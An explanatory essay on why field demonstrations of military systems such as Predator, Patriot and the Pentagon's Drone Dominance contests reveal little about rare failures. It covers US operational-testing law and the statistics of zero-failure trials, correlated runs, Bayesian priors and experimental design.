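# What field demonstrations of military systems fail to reveal about how they fail

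## How weapons are demonstrated, tested and fielded

A field demonstration is a trial or exercise in which troops try out new military equipment, often with the developer's engineers present, so that commanders can judge whether it would be useful. Since the mid-1990s the United States has also used demonstrations to field equipment quickly. Some systems have been used in war because they did well in a demonstration, before formal testing or without it.

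A successful demonstration proves that a system can work at that site, on those days, with those crews. Whoever decides to field it needs to know how often and in what ways it will fail under all the conditions it will meet, including bad weather, long hours of running, tired operators and an enemy who adapts. A demonstration covers only some of those conditions, so its success is only partial evidence. Some faults appear within hours, while others appear only after hundreds of hours of use or when an opponent tries to provoke them.

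### The terms

The Joint Countermine project of the 1990s, a collection of technologies for finding mines and breaching minefields, is a typical field demonstration. *The Department of Defense's Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations* (Joseph and Schmidt, 1998), a memorandum for the Congressional Budget Office, describes how the project's managers fitted the equipment into two larger exercises. The first took place at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, in August 1997, and the second was a Canadian and NATO exercise in Newfoundland in June 1998.

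Operators or commanders use such an event to judge a system's *military utility*, meaning whether it is worth having. They sometimes decide it is not. *Defense Acquisition* (1998), an audit by the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers 11 demonstration projects that had finished by August 1998. The users found two of them not useful enough to pursue. Eight were useful but needed no further purchases for the time being, and one entered the normal acquisition process.

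A *developmental test* checks whether a design meets its technical specification. The manufacturer may run it on prototypes that differ from the production model. For example, testers might fire a prototype rifle from a bench to see whether the shots fall within the spread that the contract allows. In an *operational test*, typical users operate the system under realistic combat conditions, and people independent of the developer evaluate the results. An ordinary infantry squad might carry the rifle through a mock mission lasting several days, with the ammunition load they would carry in war.

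Operational testers assess whether a system is *effective*, meaning that it does its mission in realistic use, and *suitable*, meaning that ordinary units can operate it, maintain it and keep it working. GAO lists maintainability, reliability, safety and supportability among the components of suitability. A rifle can easily do well on one count and badly on the other. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), raises both questions about the US Army's new XM7 rifle. The XM7 fires a larger cartridge than the M4 it is meant to replace, and POGO compares a squad carrying 140 rounds each with an M4 squad carrying 210. Which squad fights better is a question of effectiveness. On suitability, the Pentagon's testers found that the XM7, with its electronic sight mounted, had a low probability of completing one 72-hour wartime mission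 without a critical failure.

A *failure mode* is a distinct way a system can fail, with its own cause and triggering conditions. A rifle might have two: it jams when dirt builds up in the chamber, and its electronic sight goes dark in severe cold. A morning's demonstration on a clean, warm range would reveal neither.

A *learned system* is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. For example, to build a program that picks out trucks in drone video, developers give it many thousands of images in which people have marked the trucks, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its markings match theirs. Engineers look for failure modes in ordinary software partly by reading through its rules to find cases the programmers forgot. They cannot do that here, because nobody has written down what a truck looks like.

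### The formal route

A major American weapon that follows the formal route goes through developmental testing, a small production run and an initial operational test. The Pentagon may approve full production only after an independent official reports on the operational test.

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the federal law governing the military, defines an operational test as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions" of weapons, equipment or munitions, to determine their effectiveness and suitability for use in combat "by typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. The wording about users matters because a company's best operator, who has spent two years with the prototype, may get results from it that a nineteen-year-old with six weeks of training never will.

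Testers need weapons that resemble what the factory will deliver, so some production has to come before the test. Section 4231 of the U.S. Code limits this *low-rate initial production* to the minimum needed to supply the test, set up a production base and let output rise in an orderly way. Ships and satellites have their own rule. If the planned quantity is more than 10 percent of the whole purchase, the Secretary of Defense must give Congress the reasons. The practical worry behind the limit is that acting on a bad result becomes more expensive as the Pentagon buys more units before the test. In 1994, GAO reported that numerous weapons had entered production too early and later showed significant problems of effectiveness or suitability.

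The central rule is in section 4171. A major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate production until its initial operational test is complete, and the U.S. Code sets conditions on what counts as one:

- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official, must approve the test plan in writing before testing starts.
- The contractor's employees may not take part, except in whatever operating, maintenance or support work the Pentagon plans for them to do in combat as well.
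- Computer models, simulations and reviews of design documents do not satisfy the requirement by themselves.

After the testing, the Director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary of Defense and Congress receive the same report, though the Secretary may add comments to the copy for Congress. The final decision on full production cannot be made until the congressional defense committees have received the report.

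Congress created the Director's post in 1983, and the Director's office is known as DOT&E, or the test office. Operational testing was older. According to the National Academies, a 1971 law required the Pentagon to begin reporting operational test results to Congress, and the services were then told to assign the tests to commands independent of the developers. By 1983 GAO was concerned that decision-makers still gave the results too little weight, under pressure from a program's national priority, the enemy threat, long lead times and special interests. The data sheets sent to Congress left out test results and known weaknesses. A series of embarrassing weapons, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, added to the case for a separate office.

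Specific provisions support the Director's independence. The President appoints a civilian, whom the Senate must confirm, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director can give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and only advises on developmental testing, so the office never has to evaluate work it managed.

Still, section 4171 restricts only full production, not operational use. It expressly allows for the Pentagon sending a system into operational use before the full-production decision, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable afterwards. A bad report doesn't block production either. POGO points out that the Secretary may proceed, and Congress may fund the program, despite serious deficiencies reported by the Director, and gives the F-35 fighter as an example. The rule also applies only to major programs,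 and since December 2025 a note to the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* has exempted new software programs, and others that the Secretary designates, from the initial operational test.

### The fast route

The formal route is slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) puts the average expected time to a first usable capability at about 12 years across 79 major programs. People have complained for decades about how long it takes, and the Pentagon has responded with a series of shortcuts.

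The Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations, begun in 1994, made the demonstration the centre of the process. Each project was meant to take mature technology, build a few prototypes and let a military command try them in the field, all within two to four years. If the commanders liked the result, they usually kept the equipment, which the Pentagon called "residual operational capability", and the project's budget supported it for two more years. Joseph and Schmidt count 46 projects and $3.2 billion of spending between 1995 and 1998, about 2 percent of the Pentagon's research and development budget over those years.

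These projects were not legally acquisition programs, so the production rule did not apply to them. Anything worth buying in quantity was meant to join the formal acquisition process at a suitable point. But the Pentagon expected nearly half of the projects never to enter that process and their prototypes to stay with the troops permanently. GAO noted in 1998 that nobody had independently tested such prototypes for effectiveness and suitability. For the projects that did move on, official guidance allowed a system to go directly into production if its capability was "adequate", a term the guidance did not define.

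Urgent-need purchases are a second shortcut, for equipment that troops in the field lack now. Section 3601 of the U.S. Code covers, among other things, proven technology that the Pentagon can field within two to 24 months without substantial development. If the Secretary of Defense determines in writing that a gap has caused combat casualties or is likely to, a senior official takes charge, with the goal of awarding a contract within 15 days. That official may waive laws and regulations on testing that would needlessly slow the purchase. The equipment must still undergo a short operational assessment, and the person who decides on deployment must be told of any way it falls short of the original requirement. But the Pentagon may not adopt a rule that makes such a shortfall the determining factor. Leaving the choice to that person is defensible when soldiers would otherwise have nothing to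 fill the gap.

The *middle tier of acquisition*, which Congress first authorised in 2015, is the broadest shortcut in use today. Section 3602 of the U.S. Code divides it into rapid fielding and rapid prototyping. Rapid fielding is for proven technology, and production should start within six months of an approved requirement and fielding finish within five years. Rapid prototyping is for newer technology. Its aim is to produce, also within five years, a prototype that "can be demonstrated in an operational environment" and that leaves a residual operational capability, terms taken almost unchanged from the demonstrations of the 1990s.

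Many programs now use the middle-tier pathway. In February 2026, about 110 middle-tier efforts were active, and 15 of them were on the test office's oversight list, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The test office has lost many of its civilian staff since May 2025 and would have trouble taking on many more efforts.

A system on the fast route may well get a proper operational test eventually, but the shortcuts reduce the evidence available when troops start to rely on it. That evidence may consist of a demonstration, a commander's favourable opinion and perhaps a brief assessment, with little information about rare failures or performance over months of use.

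### Patriot and Predator

Two systems show what can stay hidden at that point, one of them highly automated and the other flown by people from the ground.

Patriot is an American air-defence system that entered service in the 1980s. Its basic firing unit, the battery, has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar searches a sector of sky and tracks the objects in it. A computer in the control station sorts those objects into types, such as aircraft and ballistic missiles, using rules about speed, height and flight path that engineers wrote rather than rules learned from data. A small crew watches the results on screens. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and an operator must give the order to fire. In automatic mode, the computer fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator steps in. The army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft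 and later adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles, which arrive so fast that a crew may have only seconds to decide.

Predator was a slow, lightly built, propeller-driven drone that could stay in the air for around a day. A pilot and a sensor operator controlled it from a ground station, using a satellite link when it was far away, and saw the ground mainly through its cameras. It began as a surveillance aircraft, but from 2001 it also carried Hellfire missiles, so the crew could attack a target they were watching.

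Predator was among the first of the 1990s demonstration projects and, by GAO's 1998 count, the only one to have entered production. (Joseph and Schmidt list a second, Consequence Management.) The Pentagon decided to produce Predator before it had finished developing and testing the aircraft. GAO thought the demonstration may have clarified Predator's military utility but had not shown that the aircraft was suitable.

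## How a field demonstration produces its result

The Predator demonstration could not have settled whether the aircraft was suitable, because its organisers had not designed it to do so. According to the test office's early assessment, which GAO summarised in 1998, the design left out how well the aircraft would survive attack, how accurately it located targets and how many people a unit would need to run it. Such gaps come from organisers' choices about tasks, crews and scoring, most of which they make before any aircraft flies.

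The Pentagon is now making those choices on a much larger scale. Its Drone Dominance program is a series of four contests, called Gauntlets, for small one-way attack drones. A pilot uses the drone's onboard camera to steer it into a target, where it explodes. *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (West and Metz, 2026), Senate testimony by two program officials, gives the budget as $1.1 billion and the goal as more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. The Pentagon counted 25 participating companies and picked 11 of them for orders within days of the finish.

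### Tasks, targets and terrain

Troops at Fort Benning had to find and hit a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, first with one drone and then with several in the air at once. They then hunted for targets in an urban setting. An earlier Pentagon notice to industry, quoted by DefenseScoop, had told companies that the likely tasks were a 10-kilometre strike over open ground and a one-kilometre urban strike, each with a dummy payload of at least two kilograms. Companies need such details to build anything useful, but they can also tune a drone to them. A drone tuned for fixed targets may perform very badly against a moving truck without losing any points in the demonstration.

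The first round left out jamming and other counter-drone defences, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. Moving targets, extreme temperatures and high altitude were to wait until the third and fourth rounds. Sources disagree about whether the first round included night flying. Inside Unmanned Systems lists it among the omissions, but *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, Zoldi's account of a talk by Metz, describes urban runs by day and night. The lack of jamming was probably the most serious gap, because small American drones built before 2022 had proved vulnerable to it in Ukraine.

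Some of the test conditions were accidental. Zoldi reports that Georgia's pine trees weakened radio signals on the 10-kilometre course. This did not affect the winning drone, from the British firm Skycutter and its Ukrainian partner Skyfall, because it received its commands through a fibre-optic cable. The contest might have been closer on a bare desert range, and fences and wire on another range might have snagged the cable.

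The second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson, Colorado, in August 2026, was designed around jamming and the loss of satellite navigation, but its realism was limited. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that test ranges restrict the radio emissions needed for a realistic jamming test, and that civil aviation and communications regulators are slow to grant permission. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that one of the winners, the Neros Archer AI, can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. If a range has one obvious target per run and nothing similar nearby, such software has little chance to lock onto the wrong object.

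Operational testers also face restrictions on jamming, but the Director, who is outside the program, reviews their plans and results and has to decide whether the omissions matter. The demonstration projects of the 1990s had no such check. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2002) explains that one "operational manager" from the sponsoring command planned the scenarios, judged the military utility and recommended what to do next. In the Joint Countermine project, several systems could not operate from the platforms meant to carry them, and users did not get to demonstrate critical steps such as launch, recovery and the handling of ordnance, so the project could not reveal faults in those steps.

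### Crews and repairs

Breaking Defense's *Drone Dominance* (2026) reports that about 100 service members took part in the first Gauntlet, with only two hours of training on each drone. Using newly trained operators was a strength of the contest because it exposed problems that company pilots would not have. Some drones that could in theory do the mission faltered because the controls were confusing or the instructions were poor.

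But short training can favour drones that are easy to fly. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026) quotes a statement in which program officials acknowledged that a high-performance drone that is hard to fly could score below a less capable one that is easy to fly. A unit with months to practise might well prefer the high-performance drone. The companies' own pilots flew the optional live-ammunition runs, so those runs gave no evidence about how an ordinary soldier handles an armed drone.

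Repairs can hide faults as much as expert piloting can. Suppose a connector works loose every few flights and a company engineer tightens it each evening. The demonstration ends with good flights, and the unit that inherits the equipment discovers the fault in its first week without the engineer. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1997) raised this problem about Outrider, a small reconnaissance drone meant for the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. Troops in the Outrider demonstrations were to do only basic maintenance, and the contractor would do the rest.

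The Pentagon had already made this mistake with Hunter, an earlier drone. It ordered seven Hunter systems after a user demonstration, and a later logistics trial showed that the troops could not keep them running. Operational tests limit the contractor's role to guard against this.

### The score

Organisers of the first Gauntlet scored each company from 0 to 100. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, the score combined results on the two missions, the operators' ratings and the company's estimated production capacity. Separate evaluators recorded accuracy, set-up time and the time taken to find the target. Skycutter scored 99.3, Neros came second with 87.5, and the eleventh company had 70. It is sensible to consider production capacity before ordering thousands of drones, but including it in the score meant that a company could gain points for how many drones it could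 make as well as for hitting targets.

The operators also answered whether they would take a given drone to battle. Metz said their answers correlated with all the other data, which suggests that the troops were good judges of what they had seen. They had not seen the drones under deliberate jamming, so their answers can't be used to predict how the drones would perform under it.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the drones met a standard, because one will come first even in a weak field. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) quotes a September post in which officials wrote that only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometres. The post doesn't make clear whether they were counting designs or individual flights. If they meant designs, about six of the 25 reached that distance, and at least five of the 11 companies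 that won orders did not. The officials had acknowledged the ranking's limits in March, when they called the leaderboard a "snapshot" of performance on particular missions and said it did not identify the best drones in the industry.

Operational tests set a threshold, the lowest acceptable result, for each key measure. The Outrider demonstrations had none, which was one of GAO's main objections. The 2002 audit found similarly loose standards across the demonstration program. Official guidance called for measures of effectiveness but did not specify their detail, scope or format, and the assessments of military utility varied widely in content and quality. For some projects, GAO could find no documentation of military utility at all. The Pentagon agreed to define measurement standards and reporting formats.

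### Aborted runs and published results

Suppose a team takes ten drones to a range. Two fail to start, radio interference spoils two more runs, and five of the remaining six hit the target. The organisers could report a hit rate of 83 percent (five of six) or 50 percent (five of ten). They can reasonably drop a run if the cause would not arise in combat, such as a safety officer stopping a flight because a hiker is on the range. Faulty starts and interference do arise in combat, and a unit would want to know about both. Operational testers normally write the rules for classifying such runs before the test, when nobody knows whom the rules will favour.

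Published summaries often omit the number of attempts. In the second Gauntlet, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 designs from 19 companies, and officials announced that each of the 11 designs tried at long range had "made it to 15 km". That would be true even of a design that arrived only once in twenty tries. Harper reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of that round.

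Whole projects can be left out of the results in the same way. GAO's 2002 audit found that 21 of the 24 demonstration projects it examined had delivered at least some useful technology to users. Thirteen led to formal acquisition programs, and in the other eight the troops kept using the leftover prototypes. But 46 projects had finished or ended early when the audit began. GAO could not study the rest as closely, partly because their utility assessments were incomplete or unavailable, so the 24 probably had better records than average. Delivering "at least some" useful technology is also a low standard. One of the 21 projects tried out 128 items for urban fighting and kept 32 for further evaluation, including knee pads and ladders.

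Drone Dominance is unusually open, with a public leaderboard and a website that tracks deliveries. By 25 August 2026, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered from the first round, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). Drones from three companies, including Skycutter, were still awaiting inspection. The delay may be bureaucratic, but inspection matters because troops at Fort Benning used up ten drones per team, and ten good drones are weak evidence that a production line will make thousands of good ones.

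### Demonstrations and better purchases

Despite these gaps, demonstrations improved the Pentagon's drone purchases in the 1990s. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1999) reached that conclusion by comparing them with earlier programs, in which the Pentagon committed money before learning how well the drones performed. The Pentagon committed to a drone called Aquila in 1979, before several of the drone's main components existed. It spent more than $1 billion before giving up in 1987, when operational testing showed that Aquila did not meet its requirements. Another drone, Hunter, cost about $700 million before the Pentagon stopped buying it.

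DarkStar, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, went through a demonstration project. The first prototype crashed on its second flight, in 1996, and the projected price per aircraft rose to $13.7 million, above the goal of $10 million. The Pentagon cancelled the project in January 1999 without having committed to production.

Outrider shows how GAO's praise in 1999 fits with its criticism two years earlier. In 1997 the Pentagon planned to buy three to six more Outrider systems based on user demonstrations, which GAO judged would be inadequate to justify further production. The Pentagon disputed most of the findings but agreed that production should wait for operational testing. In the demonstrations that followed, Outrider could operate at a range of 200 kilometres for only two hours, short of the goal of three to four. It needed two cargo aircraft to move it instead of one, and aviation fuel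 instead of automotive gasoline. Nobody attempted flights from ships. The Navy withdrew, and the Pentagon ordered an open competition instead of buying Outrider outright.

A demonstration can justify rejecting a system more easily than buying it. A drone that can't stay in the air long enough under favorable conditions, with the contractor doing most of the maintenance, is unlikely to do better in a war. If the drone does stay in the air long enough, the buyer still has to ask about everything those conditions left out.

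Predator's demonstration included one harsh condition, bad weather. The Pentagon sent prototypes to Bosnia in 1995 and 1996, where users found that the aircraft could not see through cloud and that ice formed on its wings. The contractor added a radar and a de-icing system. The weather exposed faults that would not have appeared on a sunny range, though later operational tests found many more.

### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

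Combat demonstrates a system with ordinary crews against a real enemy, but nobody controls the conditions and few instruments record what happened. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries fired at Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles aimed at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Television viewers saw the explosions in the sky, and that February President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged.

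An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths in the sky. To protect people on the ground, Patriot had to destroy or disable the warhead, or at least push it off course. Under stricter definitions, the Army first claimed success rates of about 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel, then lowered these to about 70 and 40 percent in April 1992. It had high confidence in a warhead kill for only about a quarter of the engagements.

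GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that about 9 percent of Patriot engagements had the strongest evidence of a warhead kill, such as radar data showing Scud debris in the air after a Patriot exploded, or a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. In the Army's other high-confidence cases, the data showed that a Patriot had come close to a Scud but not that it had disabled the warhead.

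The 9 percent figure is the share of engagements with good proof of success, not Patriot's true success rate. Poor records would keep that share low however well the missiles worked. If a Scud fell harmlessly in the desert, Patriot might have hit it, or it might have broken up on its own, as Iraq's modified Scuds often did. On a test range, cameras and instruments in the target could have shown which had happened. GAO concluded that nobody had the data to say how well Patriot had performed.

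### Stark's missed targets

Demonstrations do reveal failures when someone records the misses and the results become public. In October 2025 the German start-up Stark tested Virtus in trials with British and German forces. Virtus is a *loitering munition*, a drone that can wait in the air for a target before diving into it. It missed in all four attempts, according to DroneXL (2025), which cites the Financial Times. The Jerusalem Post reports that both strikes at the British trial, in Kenya, missed and that one drone's battery caught fire on impact. A rival company, Helsing, hit five targets at the British trial and 17 at the German one, according to Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*, so the conditions did not make hits impossible.

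Even the count of four misses may be incomplete, because it doesn't include drones that never flew. Stark brought four drones to Kenya and launched two, according to a source in Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark*. Insiders told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the company left the range early because the tests were going poorly.

The public learned of the misses through a leak that did not come from Stark, according to a source cited in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. Stark answered that it had crashed a hundred times and that this was how it tested, The Spectator Australia reports. That is a reasonable defence of development work, because crashing a prototype is a cheap way to find a fault.

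By December, Germany's top military officer, Carsten Breuer, was citing hit probabilities above 90 percent from German army evaluations, according to DroneXL (2026). Stark later won a German contract worth an initial €269 million. The improvement may be real, since two months can be enough to correct a guidance fault. But without knowing the number of attempts, the targets, the weather and the aborted runs, nobody outside the trials can tell how much of it came from a better drone rather than an easier test.

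## How many trials it takes to see a rare failure

Stark's four misses were informative even though there were only four. If the attempts are independent, a drone that hits 90 percent of the time will miss all four in about one of every 10,000 sets of four attempts. Good results are harder to interpret, because a drone that hits only half the time will still hit all four in one of every 16 sets.

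Rare failures matter because troops use military systems many times. *Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a failure could occur. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 drone flights has a 2 percent chance of appearing in a demonstration of 20 flights, but it will occur about 100 times in 100,000 flights. Thousands of friendly flights passed Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war, so even a tiny chance of misjudging each one mattered.

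### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p and that no trial affects another. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p, a tester needs enough trials that an unbroken run of successes would be unlikely if the rate really were p. The usual cut-off for "unlikely" is 5 percent, so the tester sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

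n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure rate of 10 percent, the formula gives −3.00 divided by −0.105, or about 28.4, so the tester needs 29 trials. A higher failure rate would make 29 straight successes even less likely, so a run of 29 rules out every rate of 10 percent or more at *95 percent confidence*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Rule of three | Trials needed if one fails |
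|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,742 |

The *rule of three* estimates n, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when each trial fails with probability p. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, n trials without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

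Ten successes in ten trials are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, because a system that fails that often still has about a 5 percent chance of passing all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If ten drones from a company all worked at Fort Benning, an order of 1,000 could still contain 260 bad ones. A fault that occurs 2 percent of the time has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in ten trials (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so more than four in five such demonstrations would miss it.

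The 95 percent means that a drone with a failure rate of 26 percent or more would get through ten trials without failing at most 5 percent of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that the drone's failure rate is below 26 percent.

### Runs on the same day

Ten flights on one afternoon share the same wind, the same crew and often the same batch of batteries. If the air is calm, a drone that can't cope with gusts will pass all ten. Such runs are *correlated*, so they carry less information than the same number of independent runs.

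Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per day and r is the within-day correlation. The correlation is 0 if runs on the same day are no more alike than runs on different days, and 1 if every run on a given day has the same result. For 40 runs spread evenly over four days, with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the runs give about as much information as eleven independent runs. If none of the 40 runs fails, the correction is only approximate, but it raises the lowest failure rate they can rule out from about 7 percent to about 24 percent.

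More flights on the same four days would add little information. Even a thousand flights a day would be worth only about 13 independent flights in total, whereas four more days of ten flights each would double the information. Evaluators of AI agents have a similar problem when they run many variants of one task. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that do office-type work, calculates its margins of error by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, instead of treating each run as separate evidence.

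Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons why software failures can be correlated: the inputs that trigger a fault may arrive together, a first failure may corrupt the program's memory, or conditions may grow steadily harsher. They also calculate the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify after a long run of successes. If the assessor has any suspicion that results tend to repeat, and can't expect the software to be free of faults, this minimum confidence first rises and then falls as successes accumulate, because a very long perfect record may mean that the tests are too easy or that the testers are missing failures. In some of their cases, a few isolated failures justify more confidence than no failures.

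Repairs also reduce the number of useful trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. If engineers change a drone's guidance code partway through a demonstration, the tester has to restart the count or argue that the change could not have made anything worse.

### Conditions nobody tried

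Suppose a drone makes 299 daylight flights without a failure. The probability of that result is (1 − p)²⁹⁹, where p is the failure rate in daylight. It does not depend on the failure rate at night, so the result is just as likely for a drone that always fails at night as for one that never does. If a fifth of wartime flights take place at night, the drone could still fail on 20 percent of all its wartime flights, no matter how many daylight flights it had completed without a failure.

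Engineers can sometimes use their knowledge of how the equipment works to apply trial results to conditions they didn't test. A contact fuze does not respond to light, so daytime trials are good evidence of how the fuze will work at night. But this reasoning depends on the engineers being right about the fuze, which they can't check with more daytime flights.

Testing every condition separately soon requires many flights. Two light levels, three kinds of weather, jamming on or off and a still or moving target make 24 combinations. Ruling out a 10 percent failure rate in each would take 696 flights in total without a failure, and ruling out 1 percent would take 7,176. Pooling the flights reduces the number needed but can hide a high failure rate in one condition if the system works well in most others. To avoid this, *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, estimates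 a separate failure probability for each situation.

### The 1993 limits

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) applied this kind of arithmetic to software on which lives depend. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run, on average, for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

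Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked at two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Using a program from an earlier experiment, they found that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before it was good enough, and that the last of those would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal any, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

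Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how likely software is to keep working after it has run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under one way of representing complete prior ignorance about its reliability, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). Drone software that has run for 100 hours without a failure would then have an even chance of lasting another 100 hours and a one-in-eleven chance of lasting another 1,000.

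An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can expect more, but most of the confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test. In one of their examples, after a 1,000-hour test without a failure, the observer gives the software an even chance of running for a million hours. To reach that figure, the observer had to give it a 46 percent chance before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

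Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because advanced technology also protects the crew from the enemy. Lower requirements take fewer trials to verify. A buyer might accept a cheap attack drone that fails to reach its target 5 percent of the time, and 59 independent flights without a failure are enough to rule out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence. But the buyer would want a far lower rate of attacks on friendly troops, which 59 flights can't establish.

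Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although readers had credited them with one, often one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence that testers can collect and the money available, and large fleets can extend it considerably. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers. RAND's hypothetical test fleet of 100 cars would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, even driving nonstop. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety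 engineers, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. His fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in about five months.

Jones's arithmetic is right, and the Pentagon is buying small drones in comparable numbers. But a fleet that size is already in use, so the people around it bear the risk while the evidence is being collected. The count is also valid only if the software stays the same and someone records the failures.

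### Evidence from before the trial

A *Bayesian* calculation combines the test results with a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate was, given what people knew before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on a scan. None of the 167 patients who had received it had a serious reaction, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8 percent. But the old agent caused a reaction in only 0.15 percent of patients, and nobody had reason to expect the new one to be much worse. With a prior centred on the old rate, the limit falls to 0.11 percent.

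A missile with a new battery and thousands of past firings might deserve similar treatment. A completely new drone has no such record, and the developer's faith in its methods is a poor substitute for one. Littlewood and Strigini point out nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, or much data on how often a given development method succeeds.

The prior matters most when there are few trials, and an assessor who picks one for convenience then largely determines the result. Winkler and colleagues found that after ten successes in ten trials, priors that are all meant to express ignorance can put the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate anywhere from almost zero to 24 percent.

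Conservative Bayesian methods try to avoid this by requiring the assessor to specify less about the prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor might claim only 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among those that fit the claim.

The same approach can carry evidence from one condition to another, though the evidence counts for much less in the new condition. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because hazardous situations make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving. Given that belief, 1,000 winter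 scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 in summer. An assessor would have no good reason to start with the belief that conditions are no more dangerous when a system moves the other way, from a sunny range to a winter war.

All these methods also need detailed records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record a failure but not its type, such as whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that assessors who try to make cautious assumptions about the missing detail can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

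### Varying the conditions on purpose

Testers can also learn more from each flight by choosing its conditions in advance, a practice called *design of experiments*. Suppose they care about five factors: day or night, mild or cold weather, jamming on or off, a still or moving target, and a new or experienced operator. If they fly each of the 32 combinations once, half of the flights are at night, half are in the cold, and so on, so every flight contributes to all five comparisons.

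The plan is good at finding failures that depend on conditions. If a fault appeared only at night, in the cold and under jamming, and then on half of flights, testers would have a 94 percent chance of seeing it at least once, because four of the 32 flights combine those conditions. They would never see it if they flew all 32 by day or changed only one factor at a time.

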